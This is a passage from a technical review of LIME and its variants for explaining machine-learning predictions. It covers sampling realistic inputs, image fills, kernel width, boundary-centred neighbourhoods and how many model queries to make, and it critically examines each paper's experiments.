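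MeLIME, from Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, generates new inputs that resemble the training data. It offers four generators:

| Generator | How it makes a new input | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Picks a training record within a set distance of the instance and adds a little noise | Many features, or no records within that distance |
| Kernel density after compression | Does the same with a few combined features, then converts back | Loses whatever the compression leaves out |
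| Variational autoencoder | Moves the instance's code slightly and decodes the result | Needs enough data to train the network |
| Word replacement | Replaces a random word with one that has a similar word2vec vector | The new word may not fit the sentence |

The last generator uses word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Botari and colleagues applied it to a film review that praised "elegant technology for the masses", and the results included "touching masses" and "wonderful masses". These phrases are odd, but they exposed a weakness in the classifier, which rated the review as more positive because of them.

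When data is sparse, there may be no training records within the set distance of the instance, which leaves the kernel density generator with nothing to sample from. A larger distance brings in more records, but they are less like the instance, so the explanation becomes less local.

GMM-LIME fits a Gaussian mixture to the data and samples from it, as Knab and colleagues describe. A Gaussian mixture is a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and correlations, so it can fit data with several distinct groups, which a single bell curve can't. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list extra complexity and more settings to tune as its drawbacks. A Gaussian mixture also has no hard limits, so, like Burger's correlated noise, it would still generate negative capital gains around a person who has none.

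### Following causes

In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a low income and little education. LIME gives education by far the highest score. But some of the altered customers it generates are 24-year-olds with doctorates, which Cinquini and Guidotti consider implausible because age influences education.

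Their method, CALIME, searches the training data for such causal links. It then fits a distribution to each column that no other column causes, and a regression that predicts each remaining column from its causes. To alter an instance, CALIME redraws some of the columns without causes and recalculates the columns that depend on them. In the loan example, education can change only if age changes too.

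On four datasets, CALIME's inputs were closer to real records than LIME's, and its surrogates had a higher R². The increase was smallest on banknote data, from 0.657 to 0.661, and largest on red wine data, from 0.489 to 0.683. However, Cinquini and Guidotti calculated R² on each method's own altered inputs, so the increase may only mean that CALIME's inputs are easier to fit. Their plausibility scores also call for some caution, because DLIME's inputs scored as slightly farther from real records than LIME's on three of the four datasets, which is odd because DLIME uses only real records.

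CALIME works only with continuous columns and takes about ten times as long as LIME. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences more than one column. If wealth affects both income and education but is missing from the data, CALIME may find a false link between the two and build it into every altered input.

Even a correct link makes the explanation harder to interpret. When CALIME changes education only through age, the two change almost together, so the surrogate has little information about which one the model uses. In the banknote data, CALIME found that the feature entropy influences variance, which in turn influences curtosis. It gave variance and curtosis much higher scores than LIME did. Cinquini and Guidotti count this as an improvement, but they did not check how much the model's output changes when only one of those features changes.

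### What to put in place of an image segment

LIME's image software hides a segment by filling it with the segment's average colour. This changes very little if the segment is close to one colour. Even if the colour varies a lot, the changes to the pixels can cancel out in the model's output. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models gives a segment a score of zero if its pixels all have the same coefficient and are replaced by their average, because their differences from the average add up to zero. Every segment would therefore score zero for a model that returns the average brightness of a photograph.

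A fixed grey avoids this cancellation but fails on grey segments. It also leaves a visible patch whose outline may show what it covers. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and rough shapes, so it can give a low score to a segment that matters because of its colour. SLICE, one of the LIME variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues, adapts the blur instead of using the same one everywhere. *GLIME* (2023) proposes adding random noise to the instance instead of using a reference. This keeps the inputs close to the instance, but a noisy photograph isn't realistic either.

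Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden area with something that fits its surroundings. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, first tried eight ways of choosing a flat colour to fill it with, such as black, the image's average colour and the average of the neighbouring segments. On a photograph that the classifier labelled as a band-aid, the band-aid came out as the most important segment with their inpainting method, LILI, but not with any of the eight flat-colour methods.

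LILI uses an inpainting model called LaMa. An earlier method, LIME-G, uses an older one called DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues compared both with ordinary LIME on ImageNet photographs, with InceptionV3 as the target model:

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | Segment's average colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
| Distance from real images | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, best setting | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
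| Rank agreement between runs | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

The distance from real images compares activations deep inside an image classifier, and lower is better. By this measure, DeepFill's results were less realistic than flat colour. For the saliency score, Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the part the explanation marked as important and checked whether the classifier still recognised it. The score is also better when lower, and a small crop that keeps the classifier's confidence high gives a low score.

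LILI had the best saliency score, but its advantage over LIME was small compared with the variation between images. The advantage also depended on how far the hidden area extended beyond the segment. Segmentation often leaves a thin rim of an object visible, and LaMa can rebuild the object from it. In one photograph of rose hips, LaMa restored them, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Extending the hidden area by eight pixels removed the rose hips, and the confidence dropped sharply. Across 100 images, however, an extension of three pixels gave the best score on average. With eight pixels, LIME-G scored better than LILI.

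Ordinary LIME ranked segments most consistently across repeated runs. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times on 100 images and measured how closely the runs agreed on the order of the top ten segments, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. Lindl and colleagues think this is partly because a flat fill is the same in every altered image, while an inpainted fill depends on which other segments are hidden. If half of a dog is hidden, the inpainting model may restore it from the other half, but if both halves are hidden, the dog disappears. A linear surrogate gives each half only one score, so this variation adds to the sampling noise.

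LaMa was trained on images of places and celebrities' faces, so before relying on it for X-rays or scanned documents, a designer should check some of the altered images to make sure the hidden objects are gone.

### Whether realistic inputs give better explanations

The case for realistic inputs is that they show how the model behaves in use. Training does little to control a model's outputs far from the training data, and an explanation based on those outputs may describe behaviour that never affects anyone.

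Botari and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that takes the two coordinates of a point on a spiral and predicts the spiral's length up to that point. They explained its prediction at (0, 8), where the spiral runs almost horizontally, so moving one unit to the left along it adds about one unit of length. As they expected, MeLIME gave the horizontal coordinate most of the importance. LIME favoured the vertical coordinate, and they attribute this to LIME querying the network in the empty space between the turns of the spiral.

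But LIME's explanation may be a fair description of the network. One turn further in, at about (0, 1.6), the spiral's length is about 2 units, compared with about 32 at the instance. If a network predicts both lengths correctly, its output must rise by an average of about 5 per vertical unit between the two points. MeLIME's explanation describes what happens to points that stay on the spiral, while LIME's describes how the network responds to the coordinates themselves.

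The main objection to realistic inputs is that they can cause features the model ignores to get credit. In the earlier example of two identical columns, conditional Shapley values gave half the credit to the column the model never used. A realistic sampler has the same effect on LIME's scores. When a mask hides one column, the sampler restores it from the other, so the model's output changes only when the mask hides both.

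This doesn't always happen when the surrogate uses the raw values instead of a mask. With Gaussian inputs and no penalty, the coefficients equal the average gradient, as in C-LIME, even when the columns are correlated, so a column that the model ignores gets no credit. A ridge penalty changes this. Take two columns with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and a model that returns the first. If the penalty adds λ times the squared coefficients to the average squared error, the unused column's coefficient becomes

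λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the unused column gets a coefficient of 0.225 and the used column's coefficient falls to 0.725. If the columns were independent, these would be 0 and 0.91. LIME's default penalty is usually much weaker than this. The Lasso, which CALIME uses to select features, can also pick an unused column instead of the used column it is correlated with.

Separating the effects of correlated features also takes more queries when the inputs are realistic, because one feature rarely changes without the other. For two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each coefficient in a linear fit is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as for independent features, if the surrogate fits equally well. At a correlation of 0.95, the designer would need about ten times as many queries for the same precision.

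Burger holds that a rare or even impossible input does not by itself make a surrogate inaccurate. Someone testing a model's robustness may want such inputs, but should say so. An explanation of how the model treats plausible records should not rely on implausible ones without disclosing it. Unrealistic queries also make it possible for a model to behave differently under examination than in ordinary use.

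When columns are strongly correlated, a designer can run LIME once with realistic samples and once with independent ones, after discarding impossible inputs from each. If a column scores highly only with the realistic samples, the designer can change that column alone in several instances and query the model. If the output stays the same, the column probably scored highly because it is correlated with another one. The two samplers should cover a similar distance from the instance. Otherwise the scores could differ because of distance, as in Burger's comparison with LIME's own sampler.

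## Setting the size and place of the neighbourhood

LIME uses the kernel width to keep an explanation local. The width controls how much each altered input counts, but not which ones LIME draws. If it is too large, the surrogate describes the model's average behaviour over a wide area. If it is too small, nearly all the altered inputs have almost no weight, and the few others determine the scores.

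### How the width changes the scores

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper trained a random forest on data with a wavy relationship between one feature and the target, then used LIME without bins to explain a point where the curve was falling. At a kernel width of 0.08, LIME gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve at that point. At a width of 2, the slope averaged +0.64, because the surrogate followed the trend across the whole dataset.

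A second simulation had a feature with a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect above it. LIME recovered the right slope on each side only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below 0.1 the scores varied widely between runs, and above 0.7 they approached the average of the two slopes. The usable range shrank when the relationship had more bends. For a purely linear model, any width worked unless it was tiny.

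The sign can also change when LIME uses bins. Garreau and von Luxburg show that a column's score can cancel out at certain widths. For example, suppose a model has two columns with four bins each, and returns 1 if both columns are in the instance's bins or if neither is, and 0 otherwise. Starting from the instance, moving the first column out of its bin lowers the output from 1 to 0. But if the second column has already moved, moving the first raises the output from 0 to 1. With unlimited queries, the first column's score is

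q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

where q is the weighted share of rows in which the second column kept its bin. At LIME's default width for two columns, 1.06, q is 0.34 and the score is −0.32. At a width of 0.67 the score is zero, and at 0.5 it is +0.42. Only the positive score has the right sign for a change to this column alone.

### Why narrow kernels waste queries

Narrowing the kernel reduces the effective number of rows, and the loss grows quickly with the number of columns. The effective number, (Σπ)²/Σπ² where π is a row's weight, estimates how many equally weighted rows would give the same precision. The table below applies the LIME package's formula to 5,000 altered rows with ten columns of four bins each.

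| Kernel width | Columns changed in the average row, after weighting | Sum of the weights | Effective number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 7.3 | 2,590 | 4,930 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 150 | 2,830 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 15 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 3 |

The default width does little to keep the explanation local. At a width of 0.5, the average row has only three columns changed, but 5,000 queries give about as much information as three rows, which is too few to estimate ten scores. The weights also add up to less than the ridge penalty of 1, so the penalty pulls the scores towards zero.

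### Trading fidelity against stability

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) treats the kernel width as a compromise between the surrogate's R² and the stability of the scores. A smooth function looks straighter over a shorter distance, so a narrower kernel usually raises R². But a regression slope is less certain when the inputs are close together, so a narrower kernel also makes the scores less stable. On a toy curve with one feature, R² fell and stability rose as the width increased, apart from some noise.

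OptiLIME asks the user for a target R², such as 0.9, and looks for the largest width that meets it. It searches by maximising

R²(w) if R²(w) ≤ target, and 2 × target − R²(w) otherwise

where w is the width. This function peaks where R² equals the target. Because R² varies between runs, OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next width to try.

Visani and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features in American health survey data. Each explanation took about two minutes on a laptop. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old, compared with 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach an R² of 0.9, and its scores were less stable. The two age effects are therefore averages over neighbourhoods of different sizes, which makes them harder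 to compare.

A high R² can also come from overfitting. If the kernel leaves three effective rows, a surrogate with ten coefficients can match them almost perfectly whatever the model does. OptiLIME reduces this risk by favouring large widths, but a strict R² target could still lead it to choose a width small enough to overfit. A designer can check for this by calculating R² on fresh inputs from the same neighbourhood.

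Kopper recommends the opposite of OptiLIME's rule, choosing the smallest width that gives stable scores. The two rules are useful together because Kopper's sets a lower limit on the width and OptiLIME's sets an upper one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no width gives an explanation that is both stable and faithful, at least with the number of queries used and a linear surrogate.

It may be common for no width to give an explanation that is both stable and local. Kopper explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and recorded how often each feature was among the top three at widths from near 0 to 20. Widths between 0.5 and 1 gave a fairly clear local explanation for one day, but for many other days the results went straight from unstable to global as the width increased.

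Widths aren't comparable between papers. OptiLIME's weight is exp(−D²/w), where D is the distance, while the LIME package uses exp(−D²/2ν²), so a width of 0.3 in OptiLIME corresponds to 0.39 in the LIME package. The scale of the distances also matters. deel-ai's implementation of LIME has a default width of 45 with Euclidean distances, and its documentation warns users to adjust the width to the size of the input, because otherwise all the weights may be close to zero.

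### GLIME moves the weights into the sampling

*GLIME* attributes LIME's instability to tiny weights. In its formula for images, an altered image with k segments removed has the weight exp(−k/σ²). At σ = 0.25, removing one segment reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and removing 10 of an image's 20 segments reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME keeps each segment with probability 1/2, so only about one in 50,000 altered versions of that image has fewer than two segments removed. The weighted errors are therefore far smaller than the ridge penalty, which pushes all the scores close to zero.

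The scores also become erratic, because each additional missing segment divides an image's weight by about nine million. A segment's score then depends almost entirely on whichever image lacks that segment and the fewest others, and this image changes from run to run.

Visani and colleagues suggest dropping the penalty because a model's outputs contain no measurement noise for it to smooth out. In GLIME's experiments, dropping it made LIME only slightly more stable. With so few effective images, the regression can't separate the segments' effects even without a penalty.

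GLIME instead draws nearby inputs more often and gives them all equal weight. If P(z′) is the probability of drawing mask z′ and π(z′) is its weight, the new probability is

P̃(z′) = π(z′)P(z′) / Σ π(t)P(t)

where the sum is over all masks t. LIME's weight is a product with one factor of e^(−1/σ²) for each missing segment, so the new rule is simple. It keeps each segment independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This version, GLIME-Binomial, has the same target quantity as LIME but doesn't spend queries on images that hardly count.

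To be within ε of the target with probability 1 − δ for d segments, the following numbers of images are sufficient, apart from constants:

LIME: d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²

GLIME-Binomial: d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²

These worst-case bounds don't prove the paper's conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more images, although the tiny weights are a good reason to expect a large difference. GLIME-Binomial's bound has the same exponential factor as the earlier bound for images, so it is also too large to use as a sample size at σ = 0.25.

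The main experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. Each method ran with ten random seeds, and the experiments compared the top 20 segments from each run. On ResNet18 at σ = 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered images, while GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400 images. LIME's R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. Ten people rated how well the explanations matched their understanding of correct predictions, giving GLIME 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. They rated GLIME 3.42 and LIME 2.33 for help in understanding wrong predictions.

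### What GLIME's stability figures measure

At σ = 0.25, GLIME-Binomial removes a segment with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁶), or about one in nine million. A run of 400 images with 20 segments has 8,000 chances to remove one, so only about one run in 1,100 would contain an altered image. In the other runs, the surrogate is fitted to 400 copies of the original photograph and gives every segment the same score. The top 20 then depend on how the software breaks ties. If it always breaks them the same way, these runs all return the same list, whatever the seed.

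The paper's results fit this explanation. The table compares the paper's Jaccard indices for 128 images with the number of times GLIME-Binomial should remove each segment. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the instance instead of removing segments.

| σ | Chance of removing a segment | Expected removals per segment | Jaccard, GLIME-Binomial | Jaccard, GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
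| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.952 | 0.872 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 0.596 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 34 | 0.533 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 63 | 0.493 | 0.865 |

GLIME-Binomial is most stable when it removes almost nothing. Its stability drops sharply once it starts removing segments, and recovers only to 0.66–0.77 with 1,024 images. The index of 0.952 is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is reliable. R² doesn't help either, because its formula divides zero by zero when all the outputs are identical.

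The index isn't exactly 1, so the experiment's code may differ from the formula. For example, it may use the square root of exp(−D²/σ²) as LIME's kernel, as DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries* does. The square root halves the exponent. With that kernel, the chance of removing a segment would be about one in 3,000, and 400 images would contain about three removals. Typically, at least 17 of the 20 segments would never be removed, so their scores would still contain no information about the model.

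The comparison also doesn't use LIME's default settings. The width of 0.25 is the default for images, but the paper's appendix says that the experiments used L2, or Euclidean, distance instead of LIME's default cosine distance. With cosine distance, according to Garreau and Mardaoui, the weight is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

where t is the fraction of segments removed. The two distances give completely different weights at a width of 0.25:

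| Segments removed, out of 20 | Default (cosine) | GLIME's formula (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.87 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 15 | 0.14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |

With the default settings, a half-masked image has a weight of 0.50, and the ridge penalty has little influence on 1,000 images. Kopper notes that the original LIME paper recommends Euclidean distance for images, so there is some basis for choosing L2. But the Jaccard index of 0.4 comes from combining L2 distance with a width that suits cosine distance, so it doesn't show that LIME is this unstable as most people run it.

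GLIME-Gauss avoids the problem with masks because its noise changes every image. Its Jaccard index is about 0.87 at every width in the table. It also needs no reference value, whereas LIME's most important segment often changed across the six references tested in the paper. However, GLIME-Gauss estimates an averaged gradient, as C-LIME does, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing a segment.

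In the experiments, GLIME's surrogates were most accurate at distances larger than its noise setting, σ. This is expected with many features, because independent noise of size σ in each of d features moves the input by about σ√d in total. A designer who wants a neighbourhood of radius r should therefore start with σ = r/√d rather than σ = r.

### Choosing the size directly

GLIME's main idea still holds at widths where the masks remove something. In the earlier table with ten columns, a width of 0.5 left only three effective rows. LIME could estimate the same quantity by keeping each column in its bin with probability 0.71 instead of 0.25 and weighting all 5,000 rows equally.

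This also lets a designer set the neighbourhood in terms that a user can understand. To remove m of d segments on average, the sampler removes each with probability m/d. The matching width in GLIME's formula is

σ = 1 / √(ln((d − m)/m))

For example, removing an average of 2 of the 20 segments per image means removing each segment from 10 per cent of the images, which corresponds to σ = 0.67. In a sample of 1,000 images, each segment would be missing from about 100.

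A smaller neighbourhood requires more images to estimate each segment's score with the same precision. If a segment is missing from a fraction r of n images, the variance of its score is roughly proportional to 1/(n · r(1 − r)). Removing each segment 10 per cent of the time therefore takes about 2.8 times as many images as removing it half the time, if the surrogate fits equally well. Local surrogates often fit better, which offsets some of the increase. But as r approaches zero, the number of images needed grows without limit. At σ = 0.25, a given segment would be missing from only about one in nine million images.

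### Centring on the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that narrowing the kernel isn't enough when an explanation is meant to show what separates two classes. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents and, for three points in different places, plotted the line where LIME's surrogate changes class. The forest's boundary ran in different directions near each point, but the lines had similar slopes because LIME was capturing the overall division between the crescents.

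Their method, Local Surrogate (LS), moves the sample to the boundary:

1. It draws points in a growing sphere around the instance until it finds one that the model puts in another class.
2. It draws new points evenly from a sphere around that point.
3. It asks the model for the class of each new point and fits a surrogate to the answers.

The experiment compared LS with LIME at its default width and at a reduced width chosen for each dataset. It measured how well each surrogate distinguished the model's classes in a small sphere around the instance. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

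| Dataset | LIME | LIME, reduced width | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Reducing the width was nearly enough for the crescents but made little difference on the four real datasets. The test favours LS because LS learns from classes, while LIME learns from probabilities. AUC also requires both classes, so it can't score an instance whose whole test sphere belongs to one class. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a small sphere may not reach the boundary. *ExpProof* (2025) found that a variant, BorderLIME, matched neural networks' predictions better than standard LIME with both 300 and 5,000 samples.

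US-LIME searches for the boundary by uncertainty sampling. According to *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), it gives priority to altered inputs for which the model's probabilities are close to a tie, and filters them by distance from the instance. This takes little compute, but it depends on the probabilities being a good guide to where the boundary is. In *ABLE*'s tests on six datasets and three kinds of neural network, US-LIME's average R² was 0.516, hardly better than LIME's 0.502.

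Their own method, ABLE, brackets the boundary with pairs of nearby inputs:

1. It creates 150 slightly altered copies of the instance, at most 0.2 away after standardising the features.
2. It changes each copy as little as possible until the model's prediction switches to another class.
3. It changes the result as little as possible until the prediction switches back.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the 300 points from steps 2 and 3, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

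The changes in steps 2 and 3 come from adversarial attacks, which are methods for finding small changes that alter a model's prediction. Khadka and colleagues tried four. The table shows averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and network, except that the times are averages for the simplest network only. Stability is the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after adding a little noise to the instance.

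| Method | Needs gradients | R² | Stability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | Yes | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.37 |
| ABLE with DeepFool | Yes | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.42 |
| ABLE with FGSM | Yes | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | No | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.12 |
| US-LIME | No | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.16 |
| GLIME | No | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |
| LIME | No | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |

ABLE's gain in stability is modest, and its gradient-free version was slightly less stable than GLIME. The gain in R² is much larger, but Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own inputs, as Cinquini and Guidotti did with CALIME. ABLE's inputs were within 0.2 of the instance, while LIME's could be much farther away, where a linear surrogate is less likely to fit.

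The FGSM version fits its surrogate to 300 points. They also say it needs only 300 queries, against 5,000 for LIME, but finding those points takes further evaluations of the model and its gradients, and more whenever an attack fails and must be repeated with a larger change.

Gradient attacks don't work on random forests, which leaves HopSkipJump, the slowest option. Attacks can also produce impossible inputs. For example, all 22 features of the mushroom dataset are categories, which Khadka and colleagues converted to numbers. If an attack changes one of these numbers slightly, the result may not match any real category.

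### Instances far from the boundary

A neighbourhood around the instance covers much the same inputs as one around the decision boundary when the two are close. When the instance is far from the boundary, an explanation built around the boundary describes how the model behaves there rather than near the instance.

Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant if the following score is positive:

min(income, 3) + savings/4 − 2

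Income and savings are in standardised units. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 2 has a score of 1.5, and the bank approves the loan. In a small neighbourhood around this applicant, savings has a slope of 0.25 and income has no effect, because income above 3 doesn't change the score. The nearest point on the decision boundary has an income of about 1.7 and savings of about 1.2, and the slope for income there is four times the slope for savings.

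Both explanations are correct. The first, which LIME gives with a suitably small neighbourhood, describes how the score responds to small changes for this applicant. The second, which LS and ABLE aim for, describes what would matter if the applicant were poor enough to be near refusal, which is 3.4 units away.

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) found a similar difference among its own boundary method, DBA-TAB, LIME and another local method called MAPLE. The test moved each instance in the direction its explanation suggested and measured how far it had to go to change class. DBA-TAB had the shortest distances on four datasets, followed by LIME. On three of the datasets, MAPLE's directions often never reached the boundary, even when its surrogate matched the model's probabilities well. The paper notes that LIME and MAPLE were designed to approximate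 those probabilities, not to find the boundary.

The nearest boundary may also be irrelevant to the user. It could lie in a region with no real data, or crossing it could require a change the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. With more than two classes, it may separate the instance from a class the user didn't ask about. A model that predicts a number, such as a house price, has no boundary unless the designer chooses a threshold.

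Before using a boundary method, a designer can sample a neighbourhood of the intended size around the instance and check whether the model predicts the same class for every sample. If it does, the boundary is probably outside that neighbourhood. In that case, the explanation should include the boundary point and its distance from the instance, so that the applicant can see which hypothetical person the scores describe.

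## Deciding how many model queries to make and which ones

LIME makes the same number of queries for every instance unless the user changes the setting, but some instances need far more than others. A few hundred queries may be enough to rank a feature first if it scores ten times as high as the next, while tens of thousands may not settle the order of two features that score 0.21 and 0.20. Halving the gap between two scores quadruples the number of queries needed to tell them apart, because sampling noise falls only with the square root of the sample size. Extra queries don't reduce errors caused by the choice of features, sampling method or kernel width, so a designer should settle those first.

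### S-LIME: enlarging the sample until the order holds

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let a statistical test set the number of queries. Their method picks features one at a time using least angle regression, a way of computing the Lasso. At each step, this picks the feature most correlated with the residual, which is the part of the target model's output that the features chosen so far don't explain. S-LIME then checks whether a new random sample would lead to the same choice:

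1. It queries the model on n altered inputs, 1,000 to begin with.
2. It finds the two leading candidates and calculates their correlations with the residual, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂.
3. It estimates the probability p that the second candidate would come out ahead in a new sample of the same size.
4. If p is at most α, usually 0.05, it accepts the leader and moves on to the next feature. Otherwise it draws a larger sample and starts again.

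The probability comes from the central limit theorem:

p = 1 − Φ( (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂) / √(2v/n) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each altered input contributes one term to ĉ₁ and one to ĉ₂, and v is the variance of the difference between the two terms. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the present sample and the new one. If the test fails, the next sample size is

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

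where Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For example, with n = 1,000, p = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the two values are Z_α = 1.645 and Z_p = 0.842, so n′ is about 3,820.

At this sample size, the observed gap would just reach the threshold. Even if that gap equals the true gap, random variation puts the next result below the threshold about half the time, so S-LIME may need several rounds.

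More queries don't help the test rank two equally important features. Their true gap is zero, so the observed gap shrinks as fast as the threshold does. If p were 0.45, the formula would give about 171,000 queries. The test can still pass by chance, about 2 per cent of the time at α = 0.05, but the resulting order is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the number of queries. When n′ exceeds the cap, S-LIME runs once more at the cap without testing and returns the resulting list. A user can't tell this list from one that passed every test unless the software adds a warning.

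In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the same instance and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. The breast cancer model was a random forest with 30 features. The sepsis model was a recurrent neural network that used 25 measurements at 24 time points, which LIME treats as 600 features.

| Data | Cap for S-LIME | Top feature, LIME | Top feature, S-LIME | Top five, LIME | Top five, S-LIME |
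|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one instance | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, one instance | 100,000 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer, 50 instances | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis, 50 instances | 100,000 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

For the single breast cancer instance, LIME picked the same top two features in every run, so the index of 0.61 means that their order varied, which corresponds to 15 runs with one order and 5 with the other. The averages over 50 instances show that this instance was unusually unstable and that S-LIME's gain on the breast cancer data was generally small.

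LIME used only 1,000 queries in all these experiments, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 or 100,000. The comparison doesn't include LIME with a larger fixed sample, so the gain may come entirely from the extra queries. The test itself would help by directing those queries to the instances that need them.

### Why repeated testing needs a correction

S-LIME tests again after every increase in the sample size, and each test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that ordinary tests are invalid when sampling continues until the result is significant. For example, a 5 per cent test applied after each of ten equal batches gives a false positive about 19 per cent of the time. S-LIME's α applies to each choice of feature separately. If five independent choices each had a 95 per cent chance of holding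 up, the whole list would have only a 77 per cent chance.

One of Goldwasser and Hooker's remedies is the sequential probability ratio test, which remains valid however often the designer checks the data. It compares how likely the scores are under two hypotheses, that the leading feature is really ahead and that it isn't. With a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false lead and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real one, the test accepts the leader and stops sampling once the scores are 16 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The other remedy discards the data behind a failed test and draws a new sample, with its size based on the observed gap. Both return "Failed to verify" if the budget runs out first, which is more useful than S-LIME's list, which carries no such warning.

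They also adapted S-LIME by dividing α by the number of features to select. In tests on five datasets, with 30 instances each and 50 runs per instance, the highest error rate was 6 per cent when the limit was 10 per cent. But on two of the datasets, the procedure couldn't verify the top five features. Similarly, with SHAP on German credit data, their check at the 5 per cent level couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the instances.

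### Two indices for repeated runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) provides two indices for summarising the results of repeated LIME runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. For the earlier pair of runs with a Jaccard index of 0.43, the VSI is 60 per cent.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the scores themselves. It puts a 95 per cent confidence interval around each score, calculates how often the intervals for the same feature overlap between runs, and averages the results over features. Visani and colleagues tested both indices on a credit risk model with 20 features. They ran LIME ten times per instance, which took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. A poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty made the explanations visibly unstable, and the indices detected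 the instability.

CSI is a poor guide to how many queries to make. If the intervals have the right width, those from two independent runs fail to overlap only about 0.6 per cent of the time, whether each run makes 100 queries or 100,000, because noisier scores have wider intervals. A low CSI suggests that the intervals are too narrow, or that a feature's score depends on which other features LIME selected. A high CSI is little evidence of precision unless the designer also reports the width of the intervals.

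### BayesLIME: intervals and a forecast of the cost

A single run can also give an estimate of its own noise. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from a probability distribution for the scores and updates it with the model's outputs. Their method, BayesLIME, assumes that

f(z) = φ · z + error, where the error has variance σ²/π(z)

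Here φ is the list of scores, z is a mask and π(z) is its weight. Before any queries, each score has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This is equivalent to a ridge penalty of 1, so BayesLIME returns the same scores as LIME on the same inputs. It also gives each score a credible interval, which is a range that contains the score with a stated probability if the assumptions hold.

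The intervals also lead to a forecast of how many more queries the designer needs. If LIME keeps each feature with probability 1/2, a mask entry has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of a score is about 4s²/(π̄n). Here s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error and π̄ is the average weight. After S starting queries, the number still to make is therefore

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/z)²) − S

where z here is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the distance from the score to either end. Suppose 200 queries give an error of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.5. An interval of ±0.02 would take about 770 queries in total, or 570 more. An interval of ±0.01 would take about 3,070.

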